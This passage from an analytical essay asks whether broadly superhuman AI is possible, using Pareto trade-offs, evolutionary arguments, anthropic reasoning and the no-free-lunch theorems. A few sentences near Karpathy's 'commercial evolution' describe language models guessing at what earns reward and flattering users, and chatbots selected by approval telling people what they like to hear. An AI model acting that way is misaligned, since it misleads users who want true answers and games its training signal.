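One reader answered Hoel's 2017 essay more directly in a comment, writing that a mind can certainly be useless at everything, even if it may be impossible to be perfect at everything. Some minds are therefore worse than others, and humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs are unavoidable only at the Pareto frontier, where getting better at one task means getting worse at another, and humans could be a long way inside it.

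A graph of two abilities shows what must be true for the argument to work. Skill at mathematics runs along the bottom and skill at chemistry up the side, with 100 on each axis as the highest level possible with a given amount of energy and computing. Suppose the best possible designs form a quarter circle from one axis to the other. A design that uses all its resources for mathematics is at (100, 0), and one that splits them evenly between the two skills is at about (71, 71).

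A human might score (30, 30). A designer could improve on this human in both subjects, or raise the mathematics score to 95 without lowering the chemistry score. Every design on the frontier between (95, 30) and (30, 95) beats the human at both subjects, though none has the highest possible score in both.

If the human is at (70, 70) instead, the trade-off is just as strong, but there is almost no room for improvement. With chemistry held at 70, the best possible mathematics score is about 71. The room for improvement therefore depends heavily on how far humans are from the frontier, which we cannot learn from Hoel's superorganism.

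The task is harder if the machine has to beat the best human in each subject, as a broadly superhuman system must. Suppose the best mathematician is at (60, 20) and the best chemist is at (20, 60). An AI that outperforms both in their own subjects must score above 60 in each, which no person has done. The quarter circle leaves plenty of room for such scores. But if the frontier is a straight line from (100, 0) to (0, 100), both experts fit inside it and (60, 60) does not. The design on that line with equal scores gets 50 in each subject, so it does worse than each expert in that expert's field.

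A steep enough trade-off could therefore rule out a broadly superhuman system even if every human had room to improve. This is a better argument for the sceptics than the superorganism argument, but it holds only for a fixed budget. If a larger budget pushed the line out by 30%, its midpoint would be at (65, 65), ahead of both experts.

The reader also compared intelligence with speed. Nothing can travel faster than light, but light is more than 20 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter, so the limit doesn't prevent people from building machines that outrun them. Intelligence could likewise have an upper bound far above the human level. This answers the suggestion that diminishing returns or finite dimensions must keep machines near that level. It does not show that the bound is that high, because nobody has measured it as they have the speed of light.

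### Could specialists still be easier to build?

Someone who accepts the frontier argument might still think that general systems are a poor use of effort. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on an AI discussion forum, gives an example with social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100. Three designs take equal effort to build and score (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5). The post measures a system's power by multiplying its scores, which penalises any serious weakness.

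The balanced design has a power of 1,000, the middle one 2,000 and the social specialist 2,500, so the specialist comes out highest even under a formula that favours balance. The author also supposes that specialists combine badly, so that merging a social specialist with a spatial one yields only (21, 21, 5), a power of 2,205, which is less than the social specialist's own.

These invented numbers illustrate which design somebody would want to build first. The author remains convinced that general intelligence is possible. If humans scored 8 on each ability, the balanced design would outperform them at everything but would still be the least powerful of the three machines.

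In the discussion under the post, one commenter asked how the example could be reconciled with the human record. People specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as programming and chemical engineering, and they did so before evolution had produced any specialised intelligence for that work. The comparison is slightly unfair, because evolution couldn't have selected for skill in chemical engineering before the field existed. But human specialisation does show that one general learner can take up many jobs it wasn't designed for.

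The author replied that a minimum of understanding and planning might be enough to achieve a lot, which would explain human success without implying that more of either would add much. The commenter argued that returns to general ability don't seem to diminish much between ordinary people and John von Neumann, a mathematician who also did major work in physics and computing, so it would be surprising if they started to diminish right above him. That would indeed be an odd coincidence, but one exceptional man is weak evidence about minds that nobody has seen.

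### Humans and chimpanzees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, agree with the objection that intelligence has many dimensions. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more computing hardware won't always produce more of it, and that progress can hit bottlenecks and plateaus.

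But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, and humans, who have been to the moon, are still far ahead of chimpanzees. Whatever trade-offs constrain primate brains, they did not prevent one primate from far surpassing another, so the lack of a single scale can't protect us from being surpassed by machines. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI is free of some limits on biological brains, and that there is no reason to expect the remaining limits to take effect close to the human range.

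The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that large gaps are possible, but it isn't evidence that something could be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. Humans also aren't better than chimpanzees at everything. Chimpanzees are much better at climbing trees, though this hasn't helped them very much. A species can have the advantages that decide who controls the forest without being better at everything, and people who worry about AI mostly worry about that kind of lead.

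Humans might lead partly because general intelligence makes other abilities easier to acquire, rather than simply competing with them for space. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls it a "meta-capability" for this reason and cites the range of ecological niches humans have come to occupy, though the paper otherwise challenges the value of general intelligence. An Arctic hunter doesn't need fur if he can work out how to make a coat, and the same ability would be useful in a desert. On the graph, improving this ability would raise the mathematics and chemistry scores together.

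*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on Princeton CITP's blog, uses baseball to illustrate how one person can be better than another on every dimension. A center fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, and hit with both accuracy and power. The blogger is worse at all of these than every major-league center fielder, so it is meaningful to call them better players. The post argues that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true, because it would only need to outperform us.

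One commenter questioned whether we know the components of intelligence as well as we know the component skills of playing center field, which we can measure fairly objectively. If we don't, nobody can check that a machine is ahead on every component. We can still test the machine on law exams, proofs and drug design, and a long enough series of wins would be hard to dismiss. The blogger expects machines to pass people in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which they become more intelligent.

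### A mind that can rearrange itself

Organisms face such severe trade-offs partly because they can't change their bodies to suit each task. A whale, for example, can't grow legs when it needs to walk. The reader who replied to Hoel argued that software is far more flexible, so an AI can temporarily shift its mental architecture towards whatever task it needs to do.

In the earlier example of cold and heat, an organism that could switch between the two specialist designs without losing fitness would have a fitness of 1.0 in both conditions and beat even the good generalist. Switching also gets around the straight-line frontier in mathematics and chemistry. No single design on that line can reach (60, 60), but a system that loads a mathematician's design in the morning and a chemist's in the afternoon can beat both experts at their own subjects, because the trade-off limits only what it can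 do at any one moment.

LeCun describes a modest version of this as ordinary practice. He told Manyika that researchers can train a generic model on large amounts of data from different sources, then fine-tune it on the small amount of data from a particular experiment. He also said that the models that work well for proteins today are specialised, and that more generic models are still a hope. One commenter on the forum post suggested that the closest thing to a general intelligence module might be one that acquires skills and could generate a specialised module for each new domain. This is close to the adaptable system that Goldfeder and colleagues want to build, so both sides may end up with much the same kind of system.

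Switching is less useful when a task needs several abilities together. Another commenter gave the example of Columbus planning his expedition. He had to decide how much time to spend charming royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, and each decision affected the others. Three excellent specialists taking turns would not settle how to divide the time, since somebody has to weigh their advice. The forum author thinks connecting very different intelligences might be hard in general, and points to misunderstandings between people and their computers. If so, a self-rearranging AI would be superhuman at separable tasks well before it was superhuman at running a company.

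The reader also suggested that an AI could make different trade-offs from ours, such as giving up accuracy at throwing stones at mammoths to get better at predicting the stock market. That trade-off would be very useful for most purposes, but it wouldn't by itself produce a machine that outperforms humans at everything, because humans would still be better at throwing stones.

### Strange intelligence

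Chilson and Schwitzgebel use their idea of strange intelligence to side partly with each camp. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant system", which is far above humans in some applications and far below them in others. They call intelligence familiar if it resembles ours, and AI is strange because it has a different architecture and history. Strangeness depends on how little a mind resembles ours, so a very strange mind could be either brilliant or dim.

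Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the program mislabels it. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. But a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, found that classifiers were responding consistently to features of the data that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

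The errors can still do harm, as when a strange system drives perfectly for a year and then hits a lorry it failed to recognise.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is much more likely to have a savant-like profile than to outperform humans at virtually every intellectual task. They also think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human architecture differs from AI's. They mention that machines still struggle with interpreting everyday scenes and with manual dexterity.

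A difference in architecture is a good reason to expect machines to have different strengths from humans, but a weaker reason to expect humans to stay ahead in any of theirs. On the graph, a machine at (90, 40) is lopsided but still beats the human at (30, 30) in both subjects. People keep an advantage only if the machine's worst ability stays below ours, and fast enough general improvement could raise even that ability above our level. The prediction that people will keep some advantage might still come true, because one weaker ability is enough to stop a machine from outperforming humans at everything. A machine at (90, 25) would fall short because it scores five points below the human in chemistry.

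Such a machine could still do many things that no human can. Schneider warns that anyone who expects AI to become humanlike before it becomes superintelligent may be unprepared, because a savant system never has to pass through a stage where its abilities match ours.

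## The case that evolution selected for different ends under different limits

The reader who answered Hoel's essay in The Intrinsic Perspective also pointed out that evolution did not select humans for the abilities that are most useful now. Being able to prove theorems or design drugs did not help our ancestors leave more children. If selection shaped the human brain for other tasks, within limits that engineers don't face, the brain is a poor guide to how capable a machine could be.

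The most careful treatment of this idea is about people rather than machines. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider drugs, genetic changes and other ways of making healthy people better at something. They ask anyone who proposes such an enhancement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?"

The human body is more complex than anything engineers have designed, and doctors often harm it even when they are only trying to repair it. If a pill could sharpen memory without any drawback, a mutation with the same effect would probably have spread long ago, so the pill probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed yet.

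Bostrom and Sandberg accept three kinds of answer:

1. Changed trade-offs. Selection adapted the body to the life of a hunter-gatherer, and a compromise that was best on the savannah may not be best in a city.
2. Value discordance. Selection favoured whatever left more descendants, and most people want other things from their bodies and minds.
3. Evolutionary restrictions. People have materials and methods that evolution lacked.

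If none of these fits, they advise being suspicious of the enhancement. If one fits, the fact that the enhancement never evolved is no longer evidence against it, though it may still fail for some unrelated reason.

### Algernon's law

As a teenager, Yudkowsky named the presumption against simple, major gains in intelligence, though he now expects machines to surpass humans by a wide margin. In *Algernon's Law* (1996), a guide to improving the brain by surgery, he wrote, "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story. The mouse's intelligence rises sharply after an operation and then collapses.

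Yudkowsky reasoned that the brain had grown quickly in recent evolutionary time, so its parts should not yet be so interdependent that it would be hard to improve further. If a simple mutation could make people much cleverer, it should already have appeared and spread. Since none has, any such mutation probably has side effects that reduce the number of descendants by more than the extra intelligence increases it.

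Bostrom and Sandberg estimate that a mutation that raises fitness by 10% needs about 92 generations, or 2,300 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. One that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years. A mutation with a large net benefit should therefore have spread by now if it ever arose, while one with a small benefit could still be rare. A large gain in intelligence might bring only a small gain in fitness, since intelligent people don't necessarily have more children.

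The law also covers only simple changes to a human brain. It excludes packages of changes that are harmful separately but helpful together, because such a package might never have arisen by chance. The disadvantage it predicts is having fewer descendants, which may not bother the person who has become cleverer. Yudkowsky made most of these points himself, noting that people have fast computers and can design packages of mutually dependent changes, and that what benefits our genes does not necessarily benefit us. A mailing-list message by Yudkowsky (2002) gives a softer version, in which a simple enhancement is only "probably" a disadvantage.

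Yudkowsky's main example is a person whose brain gives one ability extra neurons by taking them from others: "Paul gets more neurons, Peter gets less." Such a person would have done badly in the ancestral environment, where even the tribe's best chess player had to avoid tigers. Yudkowsky thought the exchange could be worthwhile today, because a few people with unprecedented abilities would widen the range of problems humanity can solve. This is close to Hoel's picture of many specialised minds, but the trade-off depends on a skull that holds a fixed number of neurons. Someone building a machine can add capacity for one ability without taking it from another, if they can pay for the extra hardware.

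### What a large brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, roughly twelve times as much per gram as the rest of the body. If a brain doubled in size and used the same energy per gram, someone who now needs 2,000 calories a day would need 2,400. The extra 400 calories are easy to get in a rich country, but needing them in a lean season on the savannah could have been fatal.

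A large brain is an even greater burden in infancy. Bostrom and Sandberg report that the brain accounts for about 60% of a newborn's metabolism, which puts mother and child in competition for food. A baby's head also has to fit through the birth canal, and walking upright limits how wide the mother's pelvis can be. More of the brain's growth can happen after birth instead, but this leaves the child helpless for longer, which was much more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now.

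Other animals show the same pressure. Bats that hunt in open spaces, where finding prey takes less thinking and flight takes a lot of energy, have relatively small brains. This does not mean that a larger brain would be useless to them.

Several of these drawbacks matter less today. Food is plentiful in many countries, and surgeons can deliver babies by caesarean section. Bostrom and Sandberg think an intervention that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would pass their test, because we can see both why it would have been harmful in the past and why it might not be now. But they put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability in humans at about 0.33, and *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) puts it at about 0.4. On those figures, differences in size account for only 11 to 16% of the variation in ability.

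The demands on our brains have also changed. Writing is about 5,500 years old, and hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten. But they did need to notice a predator at the edge of their vision, so the ability to shut out everything except a page of symbols would have been a liability. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that better abstract reasoning might be worth having today even if it used brain tissue now devoted to smell or to navigating by landmarks.

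If they are right, humans are not at the best point on this trade-off for modern work. But that doesn't show that one mind could have every ability at full strength, and a critic of superintelligence could accept their whole argument.

### Descendants and other goals

Contraception is the clearest case of value discordance, a mismatch between what evolution selected for and what people want. It lowers reproductive success, the one thing selection favors, and people are glad to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg compare people who modify evolved traits for their own ends to a mediocre technician who could never design a car but could easily turn a good one into a crude device for collecting rain.

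People's goals can differ from what evolution selected for, but that difference alone does not justify a change. Bostrom and Sandberg argue that even if evolution never selected for mathematical ability, a change that raises it must still have had some effect that lowered fitness, or it would probably have happened already. Many people might accept the effect if it were less interest in having children, but until someone identifies it, it could also be a serious illness.

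They apply the same test to a drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could easily have produced a substance with the same effect, so greater compassion presumably reduced fitness. It might have made people spare enemies who later came back, or help strangers who never returned the favour. The rest of society would now welcome those effects, so the drug passes the test.

Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* takes the opposite view and argues that intelligence in nature runs into ceilings. According to the article, the need for stable groups keeps intelligence fairly low throughout the living world, and human intelligence was a one-in-a-billion exception that came with language. That may be true, but a ceiling of that kind comes from the way animals compete and live together. A developer who wants a machine to find new antibiotics does not have to consider whether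 such machines could live in stable groups. The claim that human intelligence was a very lucky accident is harder to dismiss, and it matters to the argument that evolution's success shows AI is feasible.

### What evolution could not build or reach

Living things make their parts from proteins and other molecules that work in water at modest temperatures. Bostrom and Sandberg give diamond teeth and titanium skeletons as examples of things evolution could not have produced, however useful they would have been. Their third example, fast silicon chips for the brain, is the most relevant to AI.

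They also warn against using this answer too freely, since evolution has often done with primitive means what engineers cannot do with the best equipment. The brain, for example, uses only about 20 of the roughly 100 watts that an adult uses at rest. A large data centre may draw 100 megawatts, enough to power five million brains. Engineers can use far more energy than evolution could give the brain, but they are still far from matching its energy efficiency.

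Another restriction is that selection can leave a species on a local peak. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest this may explain the human appendix. Appendicitis could be fatal for our ancestors, so they would probably have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix is more prone to appendicitis, so selection may have been unable to eliminate the organ gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it all at once.

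Some trade-offs in living things come from the same kind of accident. One variant of a human gene raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the rate of childhood diarrhoea. These effects are linked only because one gene causes both, and a better design would separate them. Bostrom and Sandberg say that evolution usually does this eventually, often through other genes that counteract the harm, but that it can take a very long time. So an organism that has to give up one thing to get another may not be on the Pareto frontier, because a later mutation may remove the trade-off.

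Evolution does not always get stuck, though. The landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured had many peaks, but these did not keep populations from reaching the highest ones. A brain depends on vastly more DNA than the short stretch they varied. Even so, their result is a reason to ask for evidence of a trap in each case, like the evidence for the appendix, before blaming one for the limits of human intelligence.

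Developers of neural networks search differently. A network contains many adjustable values, often billions. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each value would affect the network's errors, then adjusts all the values together to reduce those errors. Selection involves no such calculation, and changes spread only if the organisms that carry them leave more descendants. With billions of directions available, it should also be rare for all of them to make the network worse, so training may get trapped less often than a two-dimensional picture of hills would suggest.

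But training only improves a network of a given design. Engineers choose the design, mostly by trying variations on what already works, so today's language models may be only a local optimum, as Goldfeder and colleagues suspect.

### From better people to artificial minds

Bostrom himself applied part of this argument to machines. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) ask how efficiently an engineer could evolve intelligent software, and they cite Bostrom's work with Sandberg as a guide to where engineers might do better than nature. They argue that natural selection was a wasteful way to produce intelligence because it was not directed at intelligence. Much of the selection acted on contests between parasites and immune systems. In dangerous places animals died too young to benefit from learning, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could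 select for intelligence directly, using tests that gradually become harder.

The reader who replied to Hoel made the broader claim, about AI built by any method. In Bostrom and Sandberg's terms, it goes like this:

1. No organism has a mind that outperforms humans at everything humans do.
2. This would suggest that such a mind is impossible, or hardly worth having, if selection had favoured one and been able to produce it.
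3. But selection favoured descendants, under the constraints of scarce food and narrow pelvises, and it could work only with living tissue.
4. So the absence of such a mind in nature is weak evidence about whether people can build one.

This argument seems right, but it only removes a reason to think that broadly superhuman AI is impossible, without giving any reason to think that anyone can build it.

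Some of Bostrom and Sandberg's reasons for optimism about enhancement do not apply to AI either. Two of their three answers work even if human engineers are far less skilled than evolution, because the engineers start with a working brain and only adjust it. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledge that building a car from scratch is much harder than fitting one with new wheels. AI developers have no brain to adjust, so they need either great skill of their own or some other way to borrow from what evolution has done. Bostrom and colleagues do expect that it will become more reasonable to think we can beat evolution "at its own game" as technology advances, but that is a forecast about engineers and does not follow from any difference in goals.

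The table compares the limits on human brains with what AI developers face in their place.

| | For the human brain | For AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Scarce food, with about 20% of it going to the brain | Bills for electricity and hardware |
| Size | A head that had to fit through the birth canal | No fixed limit, though larger models cost more to run |
| Time to mature | Years of dangerous helplessness | Training runs that take months and a great deal of money |
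| Materials | Living tissue | Silicon chips, which give off heat and are hard to manufacture |
| Method of search | Mutation and selection | Training on data, plus redesign by people |
| What selection favours | Surviving descendants | Test scores, sales and users' approval |

Every limit in the middle column has a counterpart on the right. Most of the counterparts are looser, and developers can loosen them further by spending more. In the last row, though, developers have replaced one standard of success with another, and the new one isn't obviously better at producing broad intelligence.

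### Ghosts and animals

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote about this change of standard in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a post of 1 October 2025. He described language models as ghosts, imperfect replicas of humanity rather than artificial animals. He thought ghosts might be to animals what planes are to birds. Hua uses this comparison as an epigraph in *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*. In an interview later that month, quoted on Willison's weblog, Karpathy said he was hesitant to take inspiration from brains because developers don't run the process that produced brains. Instead, they train models to imitate people, using what people have put on the internet.

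Developers have no existing brain to adjust, but they can draw on the results of evolution by training models on human writing. Evolved minds produced that writing, so a model that learns to predict it picks up some of what those minds could do. Language models are therefore not a clear example of intelligence independent of our evolutionary past.

*The space of minds*, Karpathy's post of 29 November, contrasts the pressures that shaped animals with those that shape language models. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world and deal with allies, rivals and mates, and he traces fear, curiosity and the drive for status to those demands. Developers train a language model mainly to imitate human text, then reward it for completing tasks and keep the versions that attract more daily users in large tests. Karpathy calls this "commercial evolution" and expects it to produce models that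 guess at what will earn a reward and flatter the people they talk to.

He also thinks animals have been under much more pressure to become general. An animal faces many kinds of problems, some posed by predators, and failing at any of them can kill it. A chatbot faces no comparable penalty for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", so it can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that looks easier.

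Karpathy overstates the contrast a little. Many animals are bad at things that don't matter where they live, and some cave fish have lost their eyes. But his main point counts against the assumption that freedom from evolution's limits must make AI broader than we are. Hunger and predators forced our ancestors to be competent at many things. If developers reward only what they can easily score or sell, they may get machines that surpass us at some tasks but have more severe weaknesses than we do at others.

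However, developers choose the tasks and can add more. If a model can't count letters, they can train it on that task. If the gaps come from what developers left out of training, they are evidence about present methods, not about a trade-off between counting and everything else. Whether companies fill all the gaps depends on what the market rewards.

AI developers can also create value discordance, a mismatch between what gets selected and what people want, without meaning to. People who use a chatbot mostly want true and useful answers, but a company that selects models by approval may end up with one that tells people what they like to hear.

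### What happens to the trade-offs

AI avoids some of the trade-offs that constrained the brain, but not all of them. The trade-off between the size of a baby's head and its mother's pelvis disappears. Others ease as budgets grow, since a company with twice as many chips can run a larger model and give up only money. But a few come from the task itself. A robot with one camera and a fixed amount of computing must still divide its effort between the object in front of it and whatever may be coming from the side, just as our ancestors had to. More computing helps with both, but the robot must still choose how to divide it.

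The argument about evolution implies that humans are probably well inside the frontier on the earlier graph of mathematics against chemistry, because evolution never selected for skill in modern subjects. This gives the frontier argument the reason it lacked to believe that humans have room to improve. But it doesn't show what shape the frontier has. If the frontier is a straight line or curves inward, the machines that make the best use of that room may still be specialists.

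Goldfeder and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same mismatch. Because evolution fitted us to a narrow set of problems, they see no reason to copy our supposed generality and would rather build specialised systems.

The mismatch alone can't support both sides' conclusions. It explains why people are poor at chess, and so why a machine could be much better. That machine could be a chess specialist or a system that plays chess among many other things. To choose between the two, we would need to know how much worse a system gets at chess when it also learns chemistry, and we can't learn that from facts about our ancestors.

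### Does evolution's success show that AI is feasible?

Some people reason in the other direction, from what evolution achieved to what engineers can do. The philosopher David Chalmers argues that if a blind process produced human intelligence, people can probably produce it too, and before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. On this view, the argument is stronger if evolution was a poor designer, because a problem that a clumsy method can solve can't be very hard.

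Shulman and Bostrom separate two versions of the argument. In one, engineers would rerun evolution on a fast computer. To estimate how fast it would have to be, Shulman and Bostrom assume that each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, and multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 calculations a second, and fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running the simulation a billion times faster than real time. The computer would therefore have to do 10³⁷ calculations a second.

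Shulman and Bostrom's estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on how detailed the neurons are. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10¹⁶, and although machines have become much faster since, they are still far below that range. An engineer could avoid much of nature's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 25 would make the version with simple neurons practical, but a reduction of 5 would hardly help. The developers of language models avoided the problem by training on human text instead.

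The other, less specific version is that if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, it should not be extremely hard for engineers to produce either. This argument applies whether or not the engineers copy evolution's methods, but it depends on evolution having produced intelligence without extraordinary luck.

That assumption is subject to an observation selection effect. Whether intelligent life evolves on most planets that have any life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, everyone who is around to ask will find that it evolved on their own planet. We would therefore observe our own existence whether intelligence was easy or nearly impossible to evolve. Moravec's birds are a better precedent, because people would still have been there to notice if nothing had ever flown.

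Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases, and Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to explain the disagreement. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up and discover you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for possibilities with more people in them. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, and learning the number makes the odds even again.

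The self-indication assumption strongly supports the idea that intelligence evolves fairly easily, since there would then be far more observers like us. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh this support, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will find that objectionable. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved gives us no information about how hard it was, so we have to look for other evidence.

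Nothing about our existence guarantees that other animals would become clever, so their evolution can help show how hard intelligence is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved good memories and tool use, and crows and elephants also became clever separately. The step from a primitive nervous system to a fairly capable brain was therefore probably not extraordinarily hard, although the worm may already have had some lucky feature that all its descendants inherited. This evidence doesn't cover the further step to human-level intelligence, which no other living species has reached.

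The timing of events on Earth provides further, mixed evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence appeared fairly late in the period when Earth can support life. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect it to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most planets like ours never produce it.

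But the time that remains also limits how many very unlikely steps intelligence could have required. In Carter's model, the chance of completing n such steps within a given time is proportional to that time raised to the power n. If Earth was habitable for 4.4 billion years before humans appeared and has another 1.1 billion to go, we arrived after 80% of the total. With seven steps, about 21% of the planets that ever produce intelligence would do so this early, since 0.8 to the seventh power is 0.21. With 20 steps the share is about 1%, and with 100 it is practically zero. So intelligence may have required several very unlikely steps, but it is unlikely to have required hundreds.

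The same model implies that at most one of those steps came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the others were steps like the origin of the first cells, engineers can skip them, because a computer runs on electricity and doesn't need a metabolism. Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence as a whole gives the argument for feasibility moderate support under the self-sampling assumption. Even if the argument fully succeeded, it would show only that human-level intelligence is feasible, since evolution has never produced anything beyond that.

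## Whether the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a general problem solver

Biology doesn't settle how much a single system could do, but some critics of general AI think the no-free-lunch theorems do. These theorems show that all methods of learning or search do equally well on average over every possible problem. Hoel uses them as an illustration, while Goldfeder and colleagues argue from them that an AI that can handle anything computable is infeasible. The theorems are correct, but most of the problems they average over are very unlike the ones people have.

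### What the theorems prove

The best-known version is about search. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered programs that look for a good option among finitely many, such as a short delivery route. A function f gives each option a score. The program tries options one at a time, never the same one twice, and can use the scores it has seen to choose what to try next. For any two programs a and b, and any number of tries m, the theorem is:

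Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here d is any list of m scores, and P is the probability that the program ends up with that list. Each sum counts every possible function f once. Each list is as common for one program as for the other, so both have the same average success under any measure based on the scores. On average, a program that moves towards better options therefore does no better than one that moves towards worse ones.

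When all functions are counted equally, every program has the same average performance, because the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. So a program that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

Wolpert had already published a counterpart for learning in 1996. A learner sees some labelled examples and predicts the labels of others. If there are two possible labels, every learner is right about 50% of the time on unseen examples, averaged over all possible ways of labelling them. Examples it has already seen don't count, because any learner could memorise those. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this restriction to the rule that a search program may only try new options. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David later proved a theorem about individual tasks instead of an average. For every learner, there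 is some task that it will probably do badly but that another learner does perfectly.

The search theorem has other conditions that real programs don't quite meet. *Social Algorithms* (2018) points out that programs may try the same option twice, and *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows that the theorem fails for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. These two conditions matter far less than the uniform average, because trying an option twice usually just wastes a turn and computers store numbers with finite precision.

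### A case small enough to check

Suppose three items are each labeled 0 or 1, and a learner sees the first two labels and has to guess the third. There are eight possible worlds, from 000 to 111. Each pair the learner might see fits two of them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any guess is right in one and wrong in the other. So every guessing rule, even one that looks perverse, is right in four of the eight worlds.

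Now suppose the items usually match. The worlds 000 and 111 have probability 0.4 each, and the other six share the remaining 0.2 equally.

| First two items | Probability that they occur and the third is 0 | Probability that they occur and the third is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.400 | 0.033 |
| 0, 1 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 1, 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 1, 1 | 0.033 | 0.400 |

One rule is to guess "the same again" when the first two items agree, and 0 when they differ. It is right with probability 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.033 + 0.033, or about 87% of the time. A second rule, which differs only in guessing the opposite when the first two items agree, is right about 13% of the time. Each rule is right in four of the eight worlds, but the first rule's four include the two likely ones.

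The example also shows that the trade-off the theorem guarantees is between problems the learner can't tell apart on the evidence it has. Being right in 000 means being wrong in 001, because the two worlds look identical when the learner has to guess. But the learner doesn't have to do worse in 111 to be right in 000, since one rule is perfect in both.

The trade-offs that rule out Hoel's superorganism are different, because knowing the environment doesn't remove them. A polar bear would overheat in a desert even if it knew exactly where it was. But a system that can easily tell a protein from a shirt can make different assumptions about each. This weakens the claim by Goldfeder and colleagues that the theorem is a reason to expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse than a protein specialist. The system might still do worse because it has limited memory, or because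 training on one task interferes with the other, but the theorem gives no reason to expect either.

### Which sets of problems the theorem covers

Igel and Toussaint explain a sharper version of the theorem in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If every function in a finite set is equally likely, all search programs tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's scores among the options gives a function that is also in the set.

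For example, a prize might be equally likely to be in any of three boxes. Shuffling the boxes gives the same three possibilities, so the set is closed, and every order of opening them takes two looks on average. If the prize is never in the third box, the set is no longer closed. Someone who leaves that box until last needs 1.5 looks on average, while someone who starts with it needs 2.5.

Closed sets are rare. With ten options that each score 0 or 1, only 2,047 of the roughly 10³⁰⁸ possible sets of functions are closed. But that count gives every set equal weight, the same kind of assumption that makes the original theorem misleading. A better reason to doubt that the theorem covers practical problems is that similar options tend to have similar scores. Swapping two stops on a long delivery route usually changes its length only a little, and shuffling the lengths among all possible routes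 would destroy that pattern. Igel and Toussaint also conclude that the sets of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed.

The no-free-lunch theorem can be extended to functions that aren't equally likely, and in these cases a pattern can help with prediction without helping with search. In the three-item example, the first two items are a good guide to the third. But the probabilities treat the three positions alike, so somebody who wants to find a 1 in as few looks as possible has no reason to start with one position rather than another.

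### What real data are like

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) tests the uniform assumption most directly. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million coin flips almost certainly require a program about as long as the list itself. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a uniform average over all data is almost entirely an average over noise.

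Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove a no-free-lunch theorem of their own. Take n examples with random labels from C classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier p satisfies:

CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log(1/δ) + c)

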